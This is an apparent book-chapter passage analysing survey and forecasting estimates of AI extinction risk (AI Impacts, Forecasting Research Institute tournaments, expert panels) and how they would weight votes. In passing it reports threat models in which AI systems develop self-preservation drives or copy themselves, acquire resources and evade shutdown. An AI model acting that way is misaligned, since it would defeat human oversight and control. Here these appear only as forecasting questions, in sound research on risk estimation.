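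According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts emailed survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The main question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also pooled the answers of 1,489 people to three versions of the question. Of these, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

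In the 2023 round, answers to the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that those 1,321 answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points and that the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%.

The median rose from 5% to 10% between the two rounds, while the mean rose by only about two points, so opinion probably changed less than the median suggests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If people tend to answer in round numbers, a fairly small shift in opinion could have doubled the median.

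Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the 2023 survey's framing of the question inflates the risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods partly answers this. The survey used four versions of the question, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, so the result doesn't depend on a single wording. But every version brought up extinction or something similar, which researchers rarely raise themselves. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

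AI Impacts also points out that 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the last page, so pessimists can't have skewed the results by being more likely to finish. But roughly 90% of the people invited to the latest round never replied. If their mean estimate were 2%, the mean for everyone invited would be below 4% instead of 18.3%. There is no particular reason to believe this, but the survey can't rule it out. The bias could also run the other way, because researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at these venues and are probably underrepresented.

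People who give a high estimate of extinction risk may still worry more about other harms. In the latest round, 83% of researchers thought that the use of AI to spread false information, such as through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought so of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

A high estimate of the risk also doesn't determine how someone would vote. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% may still want to proceed if she expects large enough benefits. When AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Attitudes may have changed since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development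 of the most advanced AI.

### The range of individual estimates

People who publish their own estimates disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. If weight were proportional to each person's estimate, Yampolskiy's vote would weigh about 10,000 times as much as LeCun's. With the formula used for the 100 voters, in which everyone also expects to gain a year, the ratio falls to about 39 to 1, because LeCun then has that year at stake despite his low estimate.

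Several people from AI companies gave estimates in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, finds 10% not unreasonable.

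Others gave much higher estimates. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These people are not a representative sample of any group. Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

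Some critics think nobody should take such numbers seriously. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that predictions of doom can't be disproved, as scientific claims must be. This is a more serious problem for the own-estimate rule than for ordinary debate, where people can ignore a number they consider baseless. Under the rule, they lose influence because of it.

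### Estimates of different things

Hubinger's 10%, Irving's 50% and Williams's 70% cover different periods and depend on different conditions. Surveys and forecasts also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) note that "p(doom)" typically means the probability of human extinction this century, and they distinguish this from the probability of extinction once transformative AI exists, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of such AI this century, and a 20% chance that it would then kill everyone, could report either 10% or 20%, depending on which probability she means.

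The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts, forecasters and the public how likely a less extreme outcome is, in which AI causes the death of at least 10% of the world's population, according to *Bloomberg*, via Insider.gr.

The Delphi survey of 272 experts used a much lower threshold again. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, it defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They gave the highest probability to AI systems that develop dangerous capabilities, at 21.5% according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*.

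The experts' estimate of 21.5% is close to the mean in the AI Impacts survey, but it could cover events that cost $100 billion, which is only about $12 for each person on Earth. An official who took 21.5% as the probability that everyone loses 40 years of life would calculate an expected loss of 8.6 years per person, even though the experts might have been thinking of a very expensive cyberattack.

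A person's stake in a vote on one launch depends on how much the launch adds to the risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if the developer proceeds minus the probability if it holds back. Even a well-defined estimate of extinction risk doesn't give officials this difference. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone whatever this developer does has almost nothing at stake. Someone who puts the overall risk at 5% but thinks all of it comes from this launch has 2 years at stake. Under the own-estimate rule, the second person should have far more influence than the first, although the first would look 20 times as worried in a survey.

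Williams's figure comes closest to what officials need, because he gave it assuming no slowdown. They would also have to ask him how likely catastrophe is with a slowdown. If he said 20%, his two estimates would differ by 50 percentage points.

### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' P(doom) estimates. He emailed 1,090 people who had published papers on AI or had worked or studied in the field, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Most of those he contacted had written NeurIPS papers. Most of the safety researchers who took part came from the AI safety fellowship in Cambridge during which Field did the study.

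Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each then read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction.

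Participants' answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a tool that its users can control, think the risks of catastrophe are overstated and want advanced AI sooner. People in the second expect advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want more caution. The two groups agree on some points, since 77% of all participants said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% also said people generally overstate those risks.

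The least concerned participants also knew the least about AI safety. One of the four concepts was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of participants had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Another was "scalable oversight", which covers ways for people to keep control of systems more capable than themselves. Among participants who knew this concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the rest.

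Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The groups are also very small. About 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so 15% of that group is about four people. Every mean Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

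A stronger correlation wouldn't show who is right either. People who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety than people who find the subject unconvincing. The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could say that they fear AI because they don't know how it works.

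Only the study's random choice of passages could separate the effect of information from the effect of prior interest. Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the ordinary news article. One short passage can't replace years of study, so Field's explanation could still be correct.

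Brighouse and Fleurbaey want voters' beliefs to be reasonably informed. Field's results show that this would be hard to test fairly, because a test that seems reasonable to its author could still disqualify more people on one side. A test on instrumental convergence would disqualify more of the people who are calm about AI, while a test on Markov random fields, one of the machine-learning concepts in the survey, would probably disqualify more of those who are worried.

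### What the public believes

Polls of the general public mostly ask people to choose between verbal labels. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. 53% thought it somewhat or very likely, and 63% thought the same about AI becoming too advanced for people to control (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). After the warnings of September 2026, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity.

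Other polls measure concern or policy preferences. NDTV reports that more than half of Americans told the Existential Risk Observatory in 2024 that they were concerned about existential threats from AI. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 83% favoured regulating AI or slowing its development.

The public is much more pessimistic about AI than experts are. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But the public generally expects AI to advance more slowly than experts do. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of forecasting surveys, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. Members of the public who expect more harm may therefore be thinking of quite different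 harms than researchers who fear superhuman systems.

A person's stake also includes what they hope to gain. In the YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Some of these people must also have thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, unless nearly everyone who thought so had never used a chatbot.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked members of the public for probabilities. Its respondents were people who came to an event at Harvard University, and they were far from typical. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean in 2023, and their median was in the 40% to 60% range. The difference has several possible causes. The respondents chose to attend an event about the danger, and they answered more than two years after the researchers.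 The organisers had also changed the question to refer to "unimpeded" AI progress and offered ranges to choose from instead of letting people write any number.

### How the question affects the answer

The wording of a question can change the answers a great deal. In its latest survey, AI Impacts asked some questions about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others about when people could automate every occupation. The two sound almost the same, but the researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2042 and the second by 2098. The researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large.

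The four versions of the extinction question gave much more consistent results, but a median of 10% instead of 5% would still double a group's weight if officials used medians.

Offering ranges has a larger effect on people with low estimates. Suppose the 100 voters choose from five ranges, each 20 points wide, and officials record the middle of each range. Ben ticks "0% to 20%", and officials record 10%, a hundred times his real estimate. They also record 10% for the thirty voters who estimate a 5% risk, while Ana stays at 50%. If weight is proportional to the recorded estimate, the ten who agree with Ana have 36% of the total, compared with 76% if people could write any number.

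Narrower ranges at the low end would solve that problem, but an answer of 50% would still be ambiguous. The person may have thought hard and reached that figure, or may have no idea. Irving compares his own estimate to a coin toss. The ambiguity matters under the own-estimate rule because someone with no idea who wrote 50% would have ten times the expected loss of someone who had studied the question carefully and settled on 5%.

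### How much influence each group would have

Suppose for now that weight is proportional to each person's own estimate, and that everyone would lose the same amount, L, in a catastrophe. A group's total weight is the number of people in it multiplied by their mean estimate and by L. The total for everyone is the whole population multiplied by the overall mean and by L. Dividing one by the other cancels L and gives

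group's share of weight = share of population × (group's mean ÷ overall mean)

so a group whose mean is twice the overall mean has twice the influence it would have under equal votes.

This formula leaves out the benefits of proceeding. It also uses each person's estimate of the overall risk in place of the risk they think one decision adds. This gives the right shares of influence only if everyone thinks the decision accounts for the same fraction of the overall risk.

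If researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were weighted in proportion to their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, the 5% with the highest estimates would have more influence than the half with the lowest. The mean estimate was 16.2%. The top 5% all gave estimates of 70% or more, so their share of the weight would be at least 5% × (70 ÷ 16.2), or about 22%. The bottom half all gave 5% or less, so their share would be at most 50% × (5 ÷ 16.2), or about 15%.

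When weight is proportional to p, the weighted average estimate equals the mean plus the variance divided by the mean. These researchers' estimates have a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so their weighted average is 16.2 + 23² ÷ 16.2, or about 49%. That is close to Ana's estimate of about 50% and far above the typical researcher's 5%.

The pooled answers from the latest round don't come with a standard deviation, but they do give limits on each group's share.

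| Estimate of the risk | Share of researchers | Possible share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 49% | 0% to 27% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 25% | 14% to 34% |
| 25% or more | 26% | 39% to 86% |

The limits are wide because people in each row could be anywhere within its range. But even at its lower limit, the most worried quarter has more influence than either of the other groups has at its upper limit.

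Adding the benefits back can strengthen this result or reverse it. With a gain of 1 year and a loss of 40, a researcher in the lower half of the 2023 survey has at most 1 year at stake, while one in the top twentieth has at least 27. The top twentieth would then outweigh the lower half by at least 2.7 to 1. If the gain were 30 years, everyone in the lower half would have at least 28 years at stake and everyone in the top twentieth at most 10, so the lower half would outweigh the top twentieth by at least 28 to 1.

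If the researchers voted on whether to proceed, own-estimate weighting would follow their mean estimate and equal votes would follow the median, so the two methods would produce different outcomes only for some gains. Assuming a loss of 40 years, the outcomes differ on the 2023 figures if proceeding would give each person between 2 and about 6.5 years, and on the latest figures if it would give between 4 and about 7.3 years.

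### Why medians and worry percentages won't do

Surveys often publish only a median, but the formula uses the mean. Suppose an assembly drew half its members from people like the Harvard audience and half from people like the researchers of 2023. The audience half would have 76% of the weight based on the means (50.5% and 16.2%), but would appear to have 91% based on the medians (about 50% and 5%). The researchers' median doesn't reflect the minority with very high estimates, who would contribute most of the researchers' weight.

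The example also suggests that an open invitation to take part would give more influence to people who worry about AI. They are more likely to turn up, and under the own-estimate rule each of them would also get more weight.

Percentages of worried people are even less useful. Imagine two countries where 53% of people say that AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the first, those people put the probability at 60% on average and everyone else puts it at 10%, for a national average of 36.5%. In the second, people say "somewhat likely" just to mean that the idea isn't silly. The 53% put the probability at 5% on average and everyone else puts it at 0.1%, for a national average of 2.7%. A pollster would report identical results for both countries, but if their populations were equal, the first would have 93% of the weight in a joint vote.

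Agreement scales have a similar problem, because weights based on them depend on how the scale is numbered. Field's participants rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. The mean was 1.57 for safety researchers and 3.57 for people in industry. Reversing the scale, so that a higher number means more concern, and using the scores as weights would give safety researchers an average weight of 4.43 and people in industry 2.43, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, the same answers would give weights of 3.43 and 1.43, a ratio of 2.4 to 1.

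The formula works for any division of the population, including by sex, age, party or country, as long as there is a proper mean for each group. For instance, if women were half of an electorate and their mean estimate was 1.5 times men's, they would have 60% of the weight. Two parties of equal size with mean estimates of 5% and 20% would have 20% and 80% of the weight. Party leaders would then benefit directly if their supporters were more frightened.

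### Taking a common estimate from a survey

Under the expert-estimate rule, officials might take a figure straight from the AI Impacts survey. The choice of figure matters mainly when some people have more to gain than others, as in the example where ten patients would gain 5 years from the new system and the other 90 people would gain 1 year.

With the 2023 median of 5%, the patients have 25% of the weight. With the latest median of 10%, they have less than 4%, although their illness is the same and the surveys took place about a year apart. The latest mean of 18.3% also gives them about 4%, but for a different reason. At 10% each patient gains a year on balance, while at 18.3% each loses more than 2 years. Officials would therefore conclude that proceeding was good for the patients if they used the median and bad if they used the mean, even though both figures come from the same experts.

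In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, far narrower than the researchers' range of 0% to 70%.

About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train the models. The answers therefore shouldn't be treated as 241 independent judgments, and an official who relied on them might be relying indirectly on the AI Impacts survey.

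The ten patients' share of the weight would also depend on the choice of model. Kauk found that more expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end of the range to 13.2% at the most expensive. The patients would have 12% of the weight if the estimate were 7%, but less than 1% if it were 13.2%.

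## Whether forecasting tournaments and structured debates yield an expert consensus

Researchers answering a survey usually give a figure after a few minutes' thought, without talking to anyone who disagrees. With time to argue and a reason to be accurate, they might agree much more, which would give the expert-estimate rule the shared number it needs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has been testing this since 2022.

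### The tournament

Its first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants. The 89 experts had studied dangers such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. The 80 superforecasters had unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, though only over short periods. Participants made forecasts alone and then revised them in teams, which wrote up the main arguments on each side. The organisers offered prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

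In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an economist who helped organise the tournament recalls spending about six months on definitions. Extinction from AI, for example, meant that AI wiped out humanity or reduced the population below 5,000. The experts and superforecasters were therefore at least disagreeing about the same event, whereas most published estimates don't share a definition.

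Accuracy was harder to reward, because forecasters cannot be paid for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers instead used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant gave a forecast and a prediction of what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and was scored on the latter.

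There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for knowing what their colleagues think, works. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring on questions with checkable answers. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group with neither incentive. But reciprocal scoring leads forecasters towards the truth only if their colleagues are roughly right, and nobody can check that for forecasts of extinction.

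The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The groups were proportionally closer on less extreme outcomes. For a catastrophe of any kind that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, Karger gives 20% for the experts and 9% for the superforecasters.

Part of the gap between extinction forecasts may hardly matter for people's stakes. Several teams argued that extinction was unlikely because AI would have little reason to hunt down people on remote islands or in the Sahara. Ana and Ben live elsewhere, so they would lose the same 40 years in a catastrophe that spared two million people in such places as in one that spared nobody. A forecast of extinction alone therefore leaves out some of the risk they face.

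Karger also warns that nobody really knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute changed how it asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction, their median answer fell from 5% to about one in 15 million. Experts may be less suggestible, but it would be surprising if they were immune.

### Why nobody changed their mind

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers would find this puzzling if participants had been sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would ever embarrass them.

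In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it is far more capable would also give an ordinary forecast for 2030 and an alarming one for 2100. People of all opinions also tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, because they spend time with people who do.

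Recruitment probably contributed to the gap too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the effective altruism movement treats AI risk as one of its main causes. So the tournament partly compared people inside a social circle with people outside it, as well as specialists with generalists.

Among both superforecasters and experts, participants with higher reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of extinction risk. If this skill is a sign of good judgment, that is a reason to prefer the lower estimates. But the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts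 with one another, so they may have already known each other's views.

### Twenty-two people who argued for longer

Critics of the tournament also thought that many participants hadn't engaged seriously with the other side. In April and May 2023 the institute tried a smaller exercise, an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, choosing them because they disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Karger estimates that each participant spent 50 to 100 hours on it.

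According to Karger, the concerned group began at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives 20% and 0.12%, so the concerned group seems to have fallen about five points while the sceptics hardly moved. The concerned group's estimate was still nearly 170 times the sceptics'.

The organisers had four possible explanations for the disagreement, one of which was that people weren't listening to each other. Karger rejects this one because, in the organisers' own judgment, the participants largely understood each other's arguments by the end. He sees no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have been enough, though someone could always argue that it would.

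The two sides may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events would eventually settle the argument. Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's minds. They expected the best of these questions to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

For example, one question asked whether METR or a similar independent AI testing organisation would conclude that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch them off. The sceptics said this conclusion would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. Their current estimate has to equal the average of their two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. If no such conclusion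 is reached, their estimate should therefore fall only to about 0.09%. The sceptics thus expected that the answer would probably barely change their estimate, although a positive finding would raise it tenfold.

Better questions might help, but probably not much. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find events that would change people's minds about AI extinction. They turned the answers into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters how they would respond to each result. They then compared the value of the most promising questions with the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments responding ineffectively, provided about 6% of that value. A well-known bet on whether a computer can pass as human provided about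 0.3%. These figures are rough because they come from only eight forecasters, but they suggest that the superforecasters don't expect to be convinced before a disaster happens.

Karger thinks there is significant evidence for the other two explanations, that the groups have different long-run expectations and different general worldviews. A belief that societies are fragile, or that governments usually respond badly to new dangers, affects a person's estimates of many risks besides AI. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of one danger tended to give high estimates of others.

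The two groups were closer on other questions than in their headline figures. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. The concerned group also gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that at least one of a wider set of disasters would happen in the next 1,000 years, including extinction and a halving of the population with a large drop in wellbeing. Karger concludes that both groups think AI is dangerous but disagree about when.

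For a government planning for the next thousand years, 30% and 40% are close enough to count as a consensus. These figures don't help much in measuring the stakes of living voters, because Ana and Ben have only 40 years left and a catastrophe in the year 2600 would not affect them. Most of the difference in their stakes comes from timing, which Karger treats as a detail of the disagreement. Some of the convergence may also come from the wider definition of disaster rather than the longer period. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a peer-reviewed account of the exercise, presents it as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration, which seems right.

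### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the forecasts of AI progress had been far too low. Participants had assigned probabilities to a range of possible results, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

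| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The outcomes surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more so. Someone with no initial opinion about which group understood AI progress better could use these results to choose between them. The experts had given each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Improvements in language models drove all four outcomes, so they clearly aren't independent. Treating them as a single event, and using each group's average probability, gives a ratio of only about 2.5 to 1 in the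 experts' favour, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent and the four ratios could be multiplied.

The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, and the superforecasters by a factor of 32. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

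The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and trends that continued.

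### Whether accuracy now is a reason for trust about extinction

The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than everyone else. If the best short-run forecasters had all been on one side, officials would have had a fairly good reason to use that side's estimate.

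Neither Ana nor Ben can therefore cite the tournament's track record as evidence for their own figure. Forecasting skill may still be useful for estimating the risk of extinction. There were few questions, the participants were all fairly good, and most of them did no better than a trend line, so the test may not separate skilled people from lucky ones.

The results on AI progress could still matter indirectly, because people who expect powerful AI sooner tend to think the risk this century is higher. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much. The superforecasters who answered it raised their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence, broadly AI that can substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters had accepted that such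 AI was coming by 2070, their estimate would have been a sixth of the experts' estimate on the same assumption and half of the experts' original estimate.

The experts' better record on MATH and MMLU is evidence that they are better at forecasting how quickly AI improves, but they could still be wrong about what it will do to people. For that record to count as evidence about extinction, someone would have to show that both forecasts depend on the same understanding. The collaboration suggests that much of the disagreement is instead about how well societies will cope.

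More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. These results will help with medium-term forecasts, but an official who has to set voting weights before then won't have them.

### What a standing panel has reported since

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT's release, so their figures are now mostly of historical interest. Since June 2025 the institute has asked AI specialists, superforecasters and the public new questions about once a month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

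Experts and superforecasters now largely agree about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. In a survey from April and May 2026, both groups gave a median 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will accept that it exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. Superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's impact on society more than the experts had since the previous summer, which brought the two groups closer together.

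Experts and superforecasters may still be underestimating the speed of AI progress. In the survey, both groups forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported about 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

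Two groups can have similar median forecasts even when the members of each group disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Forecasters may also give the same forecast for different reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some participants attribute the boom in data centres to a financial bubble, while others expect AI agents to bring companies dramatically higher revenues.

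The panel's most useful figures for stakes come from a survey in May and June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave one estimate for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant and another for a world in which, by 2030, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

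| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The difference between the two columns approximates the risk that a decision adds much better than an ordinary survey's overall probability does. If holding back kept the world on the slow path and proceeding put it on the rapid one, proceeding would add about 4 percentage points of risk by 2050, when Ana and Ben would probably still be alive.

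Even so, officials couldn't calculate a stake from this. If the catastrophe killed everyone, 4 percentage points of risk would reduce each person's life expectancy by up to 1.6 years. If it killed just over a tenth of the population, the expected loss would be about 0.16 years. If the expected gain from proceeding were 1 year, people would be better off holding back in the first case and proceeding in the second. One developer's launch is also unlikely to account for the whole difference between a slow world and a rapid one, and the two worlds might differ in other ways that affect the risk, such as how strictly governments regulate AI.

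The panel disagrees less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's figure was 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts on this question, so their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk probably did not reflect general complacency about AI.

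### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts can change the estimate more than months of debate. McCaslin and colleagues used the tournament's definition of extinction and its deadline of 2100, but the experts they interviewed gave an average of 17%, compared with a median of 3% for the tournament's AI experts. Some of this difference must come from comparing an average with a median. Most of the rest probably comes from selection, since they describe their experts as highly concerned about existential risk.

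The table applies some of these figures to the example of the 10 patients and 90 healthy people. It treats each figure as the risk that one launch adds, which is more than any single developer could add.

| Whose figure officials use | Estimate | Patients' share of all weight | Who would be better off proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration | 0.12% | 37% | Everyone |
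| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.38% | 39% | Everyone |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 68% | Patients only |
| Experts interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues | 17% | 3% | Nobody |
| Concerned side of the adversarial collaboration | 20% | 5% | Nobody |

The institute chose the people in all five rows for their knowledge or judgment, so officials could defend any row as an expert estimate. Whoever chose the panel could give the patients anything from a trivial share of the weight to a clear majority.

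The choice is also easy to overlook once a figure circulates. IDM's article on the Delphi survey of AI risks says that the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. That was the experts' median. The article omits the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the tournament had produced a single answer.

### How to combine the estimates

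Officials might pool everyone's estimates, but the answer would then depend heavily on the method. For Ana and Ben, the ordinary average is about 25%, while the geometric mean is about 2.2%.

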